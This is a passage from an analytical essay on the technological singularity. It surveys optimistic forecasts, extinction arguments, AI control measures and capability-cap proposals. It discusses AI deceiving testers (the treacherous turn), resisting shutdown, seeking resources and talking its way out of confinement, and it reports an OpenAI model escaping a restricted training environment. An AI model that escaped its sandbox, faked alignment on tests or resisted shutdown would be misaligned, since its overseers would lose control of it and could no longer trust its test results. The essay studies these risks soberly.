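It is generous to count each decade at its closing rate, and the result also depends heavily on the doubling time:

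| Assumption | Years of progress in a century | Calendar years until the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles every 10 years, each decade counted at its closing rate | 20,460 | 25 |
| Rate doubles every 10 years, rising smoothly | 14,760 | 30 |
| Rate doubles every 10 years, each decade counted at its opening rate | 10,230 | 34 |
| Rate doubles every 20 years, each 20-year period counted at its closing rate | 1,240 | 35 |

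In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, but he did not keep to one method. Doubling the rate every decade gives 20,460 years if the first 20 years' worth of progress takes 10 years, yet on the page that gives the 20,000 figure he expected it to take 14. He also put the twentieth century's progress at about 20 years at the year-2000 rate, a thousandth of his figure for the twenty-first. That comparison adds no evidence, because it follows from the assumption that the rate doubles every decade, and ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024.

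The assumption is hard to test because there is no unit of progress. Calculations per dollar are easy to count, but making computers a thousand times cheaper does not make medicine or housing a thousand times better. Kurzweil counted paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes in method, and judged that more progress was made in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole nineteenth. Someone who valued railways, anaesthesia and the germ theory of disease more highly than aeroplanes and mass-produced cars could reasonably disagree. Some measures cannot grow as the calculation requires. Life expectancy, for example, rose by about 35 years in the twentieth century, and a thousand times that gain would be 35,000 years.

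### Longer and enhanced lives

Kurzweil's most personal promise is that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living for ever. In an essay from about 2001, reissued in the collection *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), he noted that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and more than a hundred days a year by the time he was writing. He thought that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people who stayed healthy until then could keep postponing death. Life expectancy did not rise that fast, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he expected it to do so around 2030.

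The historical rise in life expectancy supports this hope less than it seems to. Much of the rise came from saving infants and children, and once nearly all children survive, large further gains have to come from slowing ageing. No treatment has yet been shown to do that in people, although some drugs extend the lives of rats.

Kurzweil also wanted people to have better minds. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and he expected links with machines to multiply that number by a million. People would think faster, download knowledge instead of studying it, and enter virtual worlds in which they could feel another person's sensations and emotions. In the 2024 book, he again expected people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud, and he dated this to the 2030s. He thinks this would not make them less human, because the habit of going beyond its limits defines the species.

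### Scientific and material abundance

The heads of AI companies have focused more on what intelligent machines could do for people as they are. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thought progress had always been limited mainly by a lack of ideas and the means to carry them out. With abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, he thought people could in theory have anything else.

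Altman described several feedback loops that would drive this growth. AI was already helping researchers improve AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Revenue from AI would pay for more data centres. If companies built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could then dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots. As machines took over building data centres, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity.

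Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), was more specific about how much faster science could go. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also argued that extra intelligence helps little where something else is scarce, just as an air force with no planes left gains little from hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, particle physicists lack data to choose between their theories, and clinical trials have to obey the law.

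Biology was Amodei's main example. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and he thought powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. If the tenfold estimate held, medicine might prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

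The tenfold figure is a guess, but Amodei gave reasons for it. The same few scientists often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. This one example gives little indication of how many other valuable ideas remain unused. Amodei said that his list of cures did not come from a rigorous method.

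He was less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" was for poor countries' economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 a head would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's. Population growth would delay it further. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour the good side on peace and democracy.

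### The argument that delay costs lives

If AI could cure most diseases, more people would die for every year it was delayed. Kurzweil made this argument in an essay from about 2001. He wrote that nobody could tell cancer patients that society was cancelling research on the verge of a breakthrough because terrorists might misuse it.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, went much further. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". He defined accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward to fulfil Kurzweil's law. Kurzweil had presented acceleration as something ethical debates could no more stop than stones can stop a stream. Andreessen presented it as something people had to fight for, which would be unnecessary if Kurzweil's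 law really were a law.

Fortune (2023) replied to the charge that slowing AI amounts to murder by asking who was seriously proposing to slow it in science and medicine. It also raised the lives that AI could in theory end. Governments could restrict the most powerful general systems and still encourage programs that design drugs. That would weaken the charge, but would not remove it if the general systems turned out to be the ones that found cures.

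The deaths that advanced AI might cause also matter. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. On the assumption most favourable to Andreessen, advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can accept Andreessen's conclusion, but the benefits of AI alone do not establish it.

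### A singularity without a sudden break

Altman opened his essay by announcing that humanity was "past the event horizon". He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The singularity would happen "bit by bit", he wrote, and each new wonder would soon become routine. He described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

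That is a fair description of exponential growth. If something grows tenfold every decade, then from any date the next decade's growth looks enormous and earlier growth looks flat, so no date on the curve is special. Vinge had allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting decades, so a slow transition alone does not mean Altman disagrees with him. The greater difference is that Vinge thought people would have to discard their models of the world, whereas Altman expected them to adapt much as they had after the industrial revolution.

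Kurzweil had already partly anticipated Altman's gradual version of the singularity. He held that growth rates would stay finite, and that history would seem to rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. Amodei rejected the term because he took "the Singularity" to mean that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he thought physical limits would prevent. Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman all still expected enormous change. The gradual version is easier to believe because it needs no runaway process. It is also harder to disprove, because Altman can count any steady improvement as part of it, whereas the absence of a sudden break would be evidence against Vinge's version.

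Gradual change is not necessarily safe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. Altman did say that companies must solve alignment first, but he gave little idea of how. Even the sympathetic, pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please called him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Amodei had shared this concern, and wrote that he usually avoided praising AI's benefits partly because it could sound like propaganda.

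### Whether a person would survive the merger

Kurzweil promised a longer life, but he recognized that this is worth little to someone who does not survive the process. Because a person's atoms change constantly, he thought of a person as a pattern, like the shape water takes as it flows past rocks. Yet if somebody scanned him in his sleep and built a perfect copy, the copy would share his pattern, and he would still object to anyone destroying the original. Replacing his neurons one by one with artificial parts seems harmless at each step, but the result is the same as copying him and destroying the original, so he concluded that he would not survive this either. He then noticed that the body replaces its own material all the time, which seemed to prove that he was always being replaced by someone else, and he left the puzzle unresolved.

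The argument is weakest where it claims that two processes are equivalent because they end in the same way. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain and takes over a role in it, and there are never two people at once. In his 2010 analysis of the singularity, Chalmers was reasonably confident that a person would survive a gradual transfer to a computer, and he considered it safer than a sudden one.

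The philosopher Susan Schneider raises an objection that remains even if gradual replacement is safe. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes a passage from her *Nautilus* article in which she grants, for the sake of argument, that microchips could take over the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness. She argues that radical enhancement would still be a major risk, because after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Her worry is about how different the new mind is, whatever it is made of. Kurzweil's plan to multiply the brain's connections by a million is the sort of change she means.

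One reply is that a five-year-old grows into a very different adult without dying. The comparison supports Kurzweil's view if survival depends only on the change being gradual, but not if there is also a limit to how much a person can change and still survive. Nobody knows whether there is such a limit. Experiments would not settle the question because, as Kurzweil admitted, the person who emerged would remember the old life and sincerely claim to have survived, whether or not that was true. Schneider therefore warns that people might unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves.

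Another reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether their memories and intentions continue in someone, not about strict identity. Those who agree may find the merger acceptable even if Schneider is right about identity. Kurzweil's recent defence, in the same *Fortune* article, is that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That may answer the worry that the merger would end the species, but it does not help an individual decide whether to go ahead. Schneider's objection mostly does not apply to Amodei's programme, because curing cancer does not require anyone to alter their mind so radically. Amodei thought uploading was possible in principle but probably not within the 5 to 10 years he was describing.

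### Unequal access

The gains might also go mainly to people who are already rich. Amodei said it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI improved life in developed countries and did little for the rest. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He based this on the campaigns that have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio, and on the fact that new treatments can be easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose, for example, needs far less organisation than treating every new infection. Within rich countries, he expected markets to lower prices and voters to demand access. He thought wealth inequality would be harder to deal with.

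Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not concentrated in any one person, company or country. Andreessen trusted competition to do this. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of new technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest goes to society.

That estimate is a serious reply to the charge that only inventors profit, but it describes an economy in which most people earned wages and could buy the cheaper goods. Andreessen argued that jobs would be safe because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He also expected wages to rise, because markets pay workers according to how much they add to output, and technology lets them add more. Comparative advantage shows that people would still have something useful to trade, but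 not that they could live on what they earned. And technology does not raise the value of a person's work if it can replace that person cheaply. If a machine could do an hour of someone's work for a few cents, an employer would have no reason to pay much more.

### Loss of purpose

Even people with plenty of money might miss being needed. Andreessen rejected a universal basic income on these grounds, saying it would turn people into "zoo animals". Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would invent new ones. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and that future jobs may look just as fake to us but feel important to the people doing them. He also thought people would keep caring about what other people did, and would care much less about machines.

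Andreessen thought the need for human work would never run out because people's wants are infinite, but infinite wants guarantee only that there will always be work, and machines might do most of it. Altman's point about caring is stronger, and chess gives it some support, since people kept playing and watching human games long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. However, chess professionals earn their living from spectators and pupils who want to see or learn how people play. A patient wants a cure and cares little who finds it, so a medical researcher whose work a machine could do faster would have less reason to feel needed. The more fully Amodei's hopes for biology came true, the more researchers would be in that position.

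## The singularity as a threat

Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that the human race might go extinct, and that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He thought a superhuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components of larger minds, and that some of them might only process signals. He also thought that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

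### Confinement and competition

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. For every minute the captors have to think, the prisoner has almost two years. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also free the prisoner if the captors followed it.

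The plan works only if the captors take the prisoner's advice. Captors who ignored all of it would be safer, but they would have no reason to keep a prisoner. The more they use its answers, the more chances it has to influence them. The assumption that the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its captors also matters. At the top speed Amodei imagined, 100 times human, the prisoner would get an hour and forty minutes of thinking time for each minute that passes for its captors, a much smaller advantage.

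Vinge was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, which competition would lead people to build. He thought competition also made the singularity itself unavoidable, if it was possible at all. Even if every government feared it, advances in automation would bring such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else made them first. He thought people would have some influence over how the singularity began, since small actions could have large effects, but admitted that perhaps nobody would know which actions were right.

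### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy brought a similar fear to a much larger readership with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* essay about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms and molecules). Joy thought these technologies could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to use them. A nuclear bomb explodes only once and takes rare materials and a large industrial effort to build, while an engineered germ can spread and may take little more than knowledge and ordinary equipment to make.

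In 1986, Drexler showed how quickly self-copying machines could multiply. If a microscopic machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, and every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, from one to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The calculation leaves out energy and raw materials, which would run short at some point. Joy thought that intelligent robots, which he considered possible by about 2030, might also copy themselves and eventually displace people.

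Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that they had stopped, and scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he hoped, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades.

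John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both studied how people use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision for predicting how the technologies would develop but leaving out how societies would respond. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on AGI would fail because the same research has harmless uses and is easy to hide. He wanted safe AI to advance faster than other kinds. Drexler himself came to think that nanotechnology could work without self-copying machines. In 2008 *Wired* revisited the essay and found that the technologies were still far from what Joy had feared.

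The delay weakens Joy's sense of urgency more than his reasoning. McGinnis's point about hiding AI development is also weaker now, because training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to conceal. That may change if researchers find ways to train such models with far fewer chips.

### The argument from indifference

Many of Joy's dangers depended on someone misusing a technology. Yudkowsky developed an argument that needs no human villain, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated it for modern AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Suppose that a company builds a superintelligence. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

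1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A system can be extremely good at working out how to achieve things and still have almost any aim, including a pointless one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could lead to the same good scores.
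3. Most goals reward gaining resources and resisting shutdown. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it can usually achieve more with extra money, energy and computers, and it will probably fail if somebody switches it off or changes its aims.
4. A system far more capable than people would prevail in a conflict over those resources, and people would lose what they need to live.

The machine in this argument is indifferent to people, much as a company that floods a valley for a reservoir is indifferent to the ants it drowns. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth into paperclips because people and their cities are made of usable matter. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, likewise wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that misalignment requires neither consciousness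 nor malicious intent.

Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reject the orthogonality thesis, holding that a fully rational mind would recognise what is right and act on it. Yudkowsky once expected something similar. But intelligence does not make fraudsters more honest, and even if perfect reason did lead to morality, a machine could be dangerously capable long before its reason was perfect. A more important limit of the thesis is that it concerns only what is possible. Companies train their models on human writing and then on human judgements of their behaviour, so the resulting goals are unlikely to be a random draw from all possible goals. Whether they are close enough to what people want depends on training.

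Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, while developers can adjust every connection in a network, test the result and adjust again. That is a real difference, and today's models do mostly try to do what people ask. But a system with the right goals and a system that had only learned to pass the tests would behave alike in the tests. Bostrom calls the moment when the second kind of system becomes strong enough to stop pretending the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour therefore does little to refute the argument, which should worry its supporters too. Researchers can get a different kind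 of evidence by examining a network's internal workings, though their methods are still incomplete.

The claim about resources and shutdown fits some goals much better than others. A system that only has to book a flight, and is finished once it has the ticket, gains little from owning a power station. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues also showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose that a machine wants what its owner wants but is unsure whether a plan is good. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10:

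| What the machine does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Carries out the plan without asking | 8 |
| Lets an owner who never errs decide | 9 |
| Lets an owner who errs one time in five decide | 7 |

The machine does best by deferring to an owner who never errs, because the owner will stop a bad plan, but it does better to ignore the off switch if the owner is wrong a fifth of the time. Uncertainty about what people want can therefore make a machine accept correction, but the effect fades as that uncertainty shrinks or as people's judgement becomes worse relative to the machine's. A superintelligence might well be in that position. The result also assumes that the machine shares its owner's goals, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

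Critics point out that a superintelligence would not necessarily prevail over people, because intelligence is not the same as power. It would need factories, laboratories and time for experiments, and people could cut off its electricity. In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson argued that many systems would improve together and exchange ideas, so no single one would get far ahead of the rest of the world. However, a program can copy itself, earn money and pay people to do physical work. It could also wait until people had given it the factories, which companies have good reason to do. Rival AI systems would help to contain it only if people could trust them.

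The chance of extinction depends heavily on one's confidence in each claim. If someone gives each of the four claims a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 81 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. A 6 per cent chance of extinction would still be a strong reason for precautions, but it is far from the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Much of the gap comes from their view of training, which is also the claim that experiments can do most to test.

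### Dangers short of extinction

People could lose control of the future without dying out. Sam Altman said in a November 2026 interview that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without any rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines took over most of these roles, institutions could keep running smoothly while responding less and less to what people wanted.

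Even if alignment succeeded, a few people could still gain enormous power, and alignment could make this danger worse. A dictator needs thousands of officials and soldiers to obey, and coups sometimes fail because these people refuse. An army of machines that always did what its owner intended would be perfectly aligned and would never refuse. People who worry about this may therefore want control of AI to be widely shared, whereas those who worry most about Joy's small groups may want it restricted to a few.

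People could also lose their sense of purpose if machines did everything better. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted some of this worry, saying that such a future "would be unfulfilling", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Unlike extinction, that future would leave people able to change their minds, as long as they had kept control.

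### Control in time

Pessimists and optimists often make the same forecast. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave a much better world as a main reason for building the technology, but the company's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic". Amodei, who hopes that AI will cure most diseases, signed the statement on extinction in 2023. OpenAI and Amodei differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on whether people can learn to control such systems before somebody builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody is close to knowing how and that companies should stop. The companies have mostly expected to learn as they go, using each generation of models to help make the next one safer.

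The difference has narrowed. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a podcast in which Altman called himself a natural accelerationist but said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He had regretfully come to believe that AI companies need common limits on how fast and how far it goes. This is a notable change from "The Gentle Singularity", in which he did not ask for such limits.

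It is hard to tell how well the work on control is going. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. The treacherous turn is also a practical problem for testing, because when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training has simply taught it to do well on such tests.

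### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risks from the company's own models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It argued that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

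METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

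Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their verdict is evidence against an imminent catastrophe from the models of that summer. But when a model is safe because it could not do much harm, its safety gives no assurance about the more capable models Anthropic intends to build.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different part of the same report, on AI systems that speed up AI research. It again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This matters because AI-driven research could shorten the time left to develop ways of controlling AI.

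### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how the model, while trying to answer a research question, found a gap in the restrictions and used it to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

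OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had checked its repairs and tested them against further attacks. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI also decided to abandon that model and train a new one from scratch. It had already slowed down once that summer, when another unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

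The September incident looks like a small example of the argument from indifference. Nobody had given the model a goal of escaping. It had a question to answer, and the restriction blocked outside help that was useful for answering it. But as far as the published account shows, the model did not try to prevent anyone from stopping it, and a person did. Consulting a chatbot is also very different from competing with humanity for resources. The failure of the automatic shutdown is more worrying, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and still took hours to end it.

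The pause also bears on Vinge's claim about competition, since a leading company stopped its most important work for safety reasons while its rivals carried on. But it stopped for only eleven days, and after an embarrassing failure, so the pause is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for years because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safeguards for each stage from research to public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers for gaps. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and reviews before staff start using a model and again before its release.

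Cutting the response time from hours to seconds is a large improvement against models like the one that escaped in September. But 35 seconds is like an hour to a mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, and more than a year to Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times as fast. A quick switch would be little use against a mind like the prisoner's without other ways of controlling it.

### Limits on capability

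On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They did not think alignment alone would be enough, and warned that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

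Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word fragment. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss for that fragment is −ln *p*. Researchers average the loss over a long text, and then

perplexity = e^(average loss).

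A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI runs the test on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The later models are far more capable despite this small numerical difference, and the formula does not predict which abilities will appear if perplexity falls further.

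Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it leaves out much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would encourage more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

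Loss can miss gains in capability. GPT-4o and o1, an early model trained to reason at length, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. Mowshowitz still thought the measure highly useful alongside others.

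Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. He looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that at a fixed perplexity their capabilities still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies, progress that now takes one year would take nearly two under a cap. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 35 to 75 per cent. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into everything else. Kaplan warned that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to take this warning seriously is that rewarding results can teach a model to get them by means its developers never intended.

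Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. The education technologist Downes (2026), in the short comment *People must remain in control of the future*, called their essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Critics had another reason to be suspicious, because Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) had reported in April that Brockman was the largest donor to a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

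Downes's verdict seems too harsh, since an agreement has to start with someone proposing a measure, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its scores. But McGinnis's old objection to Joy, that nobody could verify a ban, applies here too. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the scores or easily check them. Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies. METR had tried something close to this at Anthropic that autumn, with extensive access to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states its overall conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

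## The singularity as a fantasy: the arguments that no such break will come

People who call the singularity a fantasy often attack Kurzweil's curves or the promise of immortality, but the argument Chalmers published in 2010 relies on neither. He wrote it as a series of steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

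1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. The condition does not make the argument trivially true, because if machines proved unable to design better machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater. The dates are cautious, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

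Chalmers expects AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. He gave this second argument less weight in his 2012 reply to critics. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on one of those planets. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

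The step from human-level AI to AI that exceeds human intelligence (AI+) depends on how people build the AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to produce geniuses, and a more exact copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train a system for longer.

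The step to AI++ comes from Good and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains shrink quickly enough, which is consistent with Good's argument, the total gain stays small however many generations follow.

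Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities is small on the scale that runs from mice to AI++, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, because several other people designed computers at about the same time, which suggests that the ideas and electronics of the 1940s mattered as well as Turing's talent. It is also hard to infer from a comparison between two people whether the fortieth generation of machines could improve on the thirty-ninth.

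In his reply to 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics, only three of whom dealt with his premises in detail. About fifteen endorsed the singularity or discussed it sympathetically. He was mildly disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the whole case might depend on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but doesn't guarantee that the next generation is possible, which Chalmers agreed critics could still question.

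A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. An AI designer can change the system that does the learning, whereas a teacher must work with the brains pupils already have. This is a reason to expect more improvement from AI, but not to expect it to continue at the same rate for 49 generations.

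### Whether machines can think

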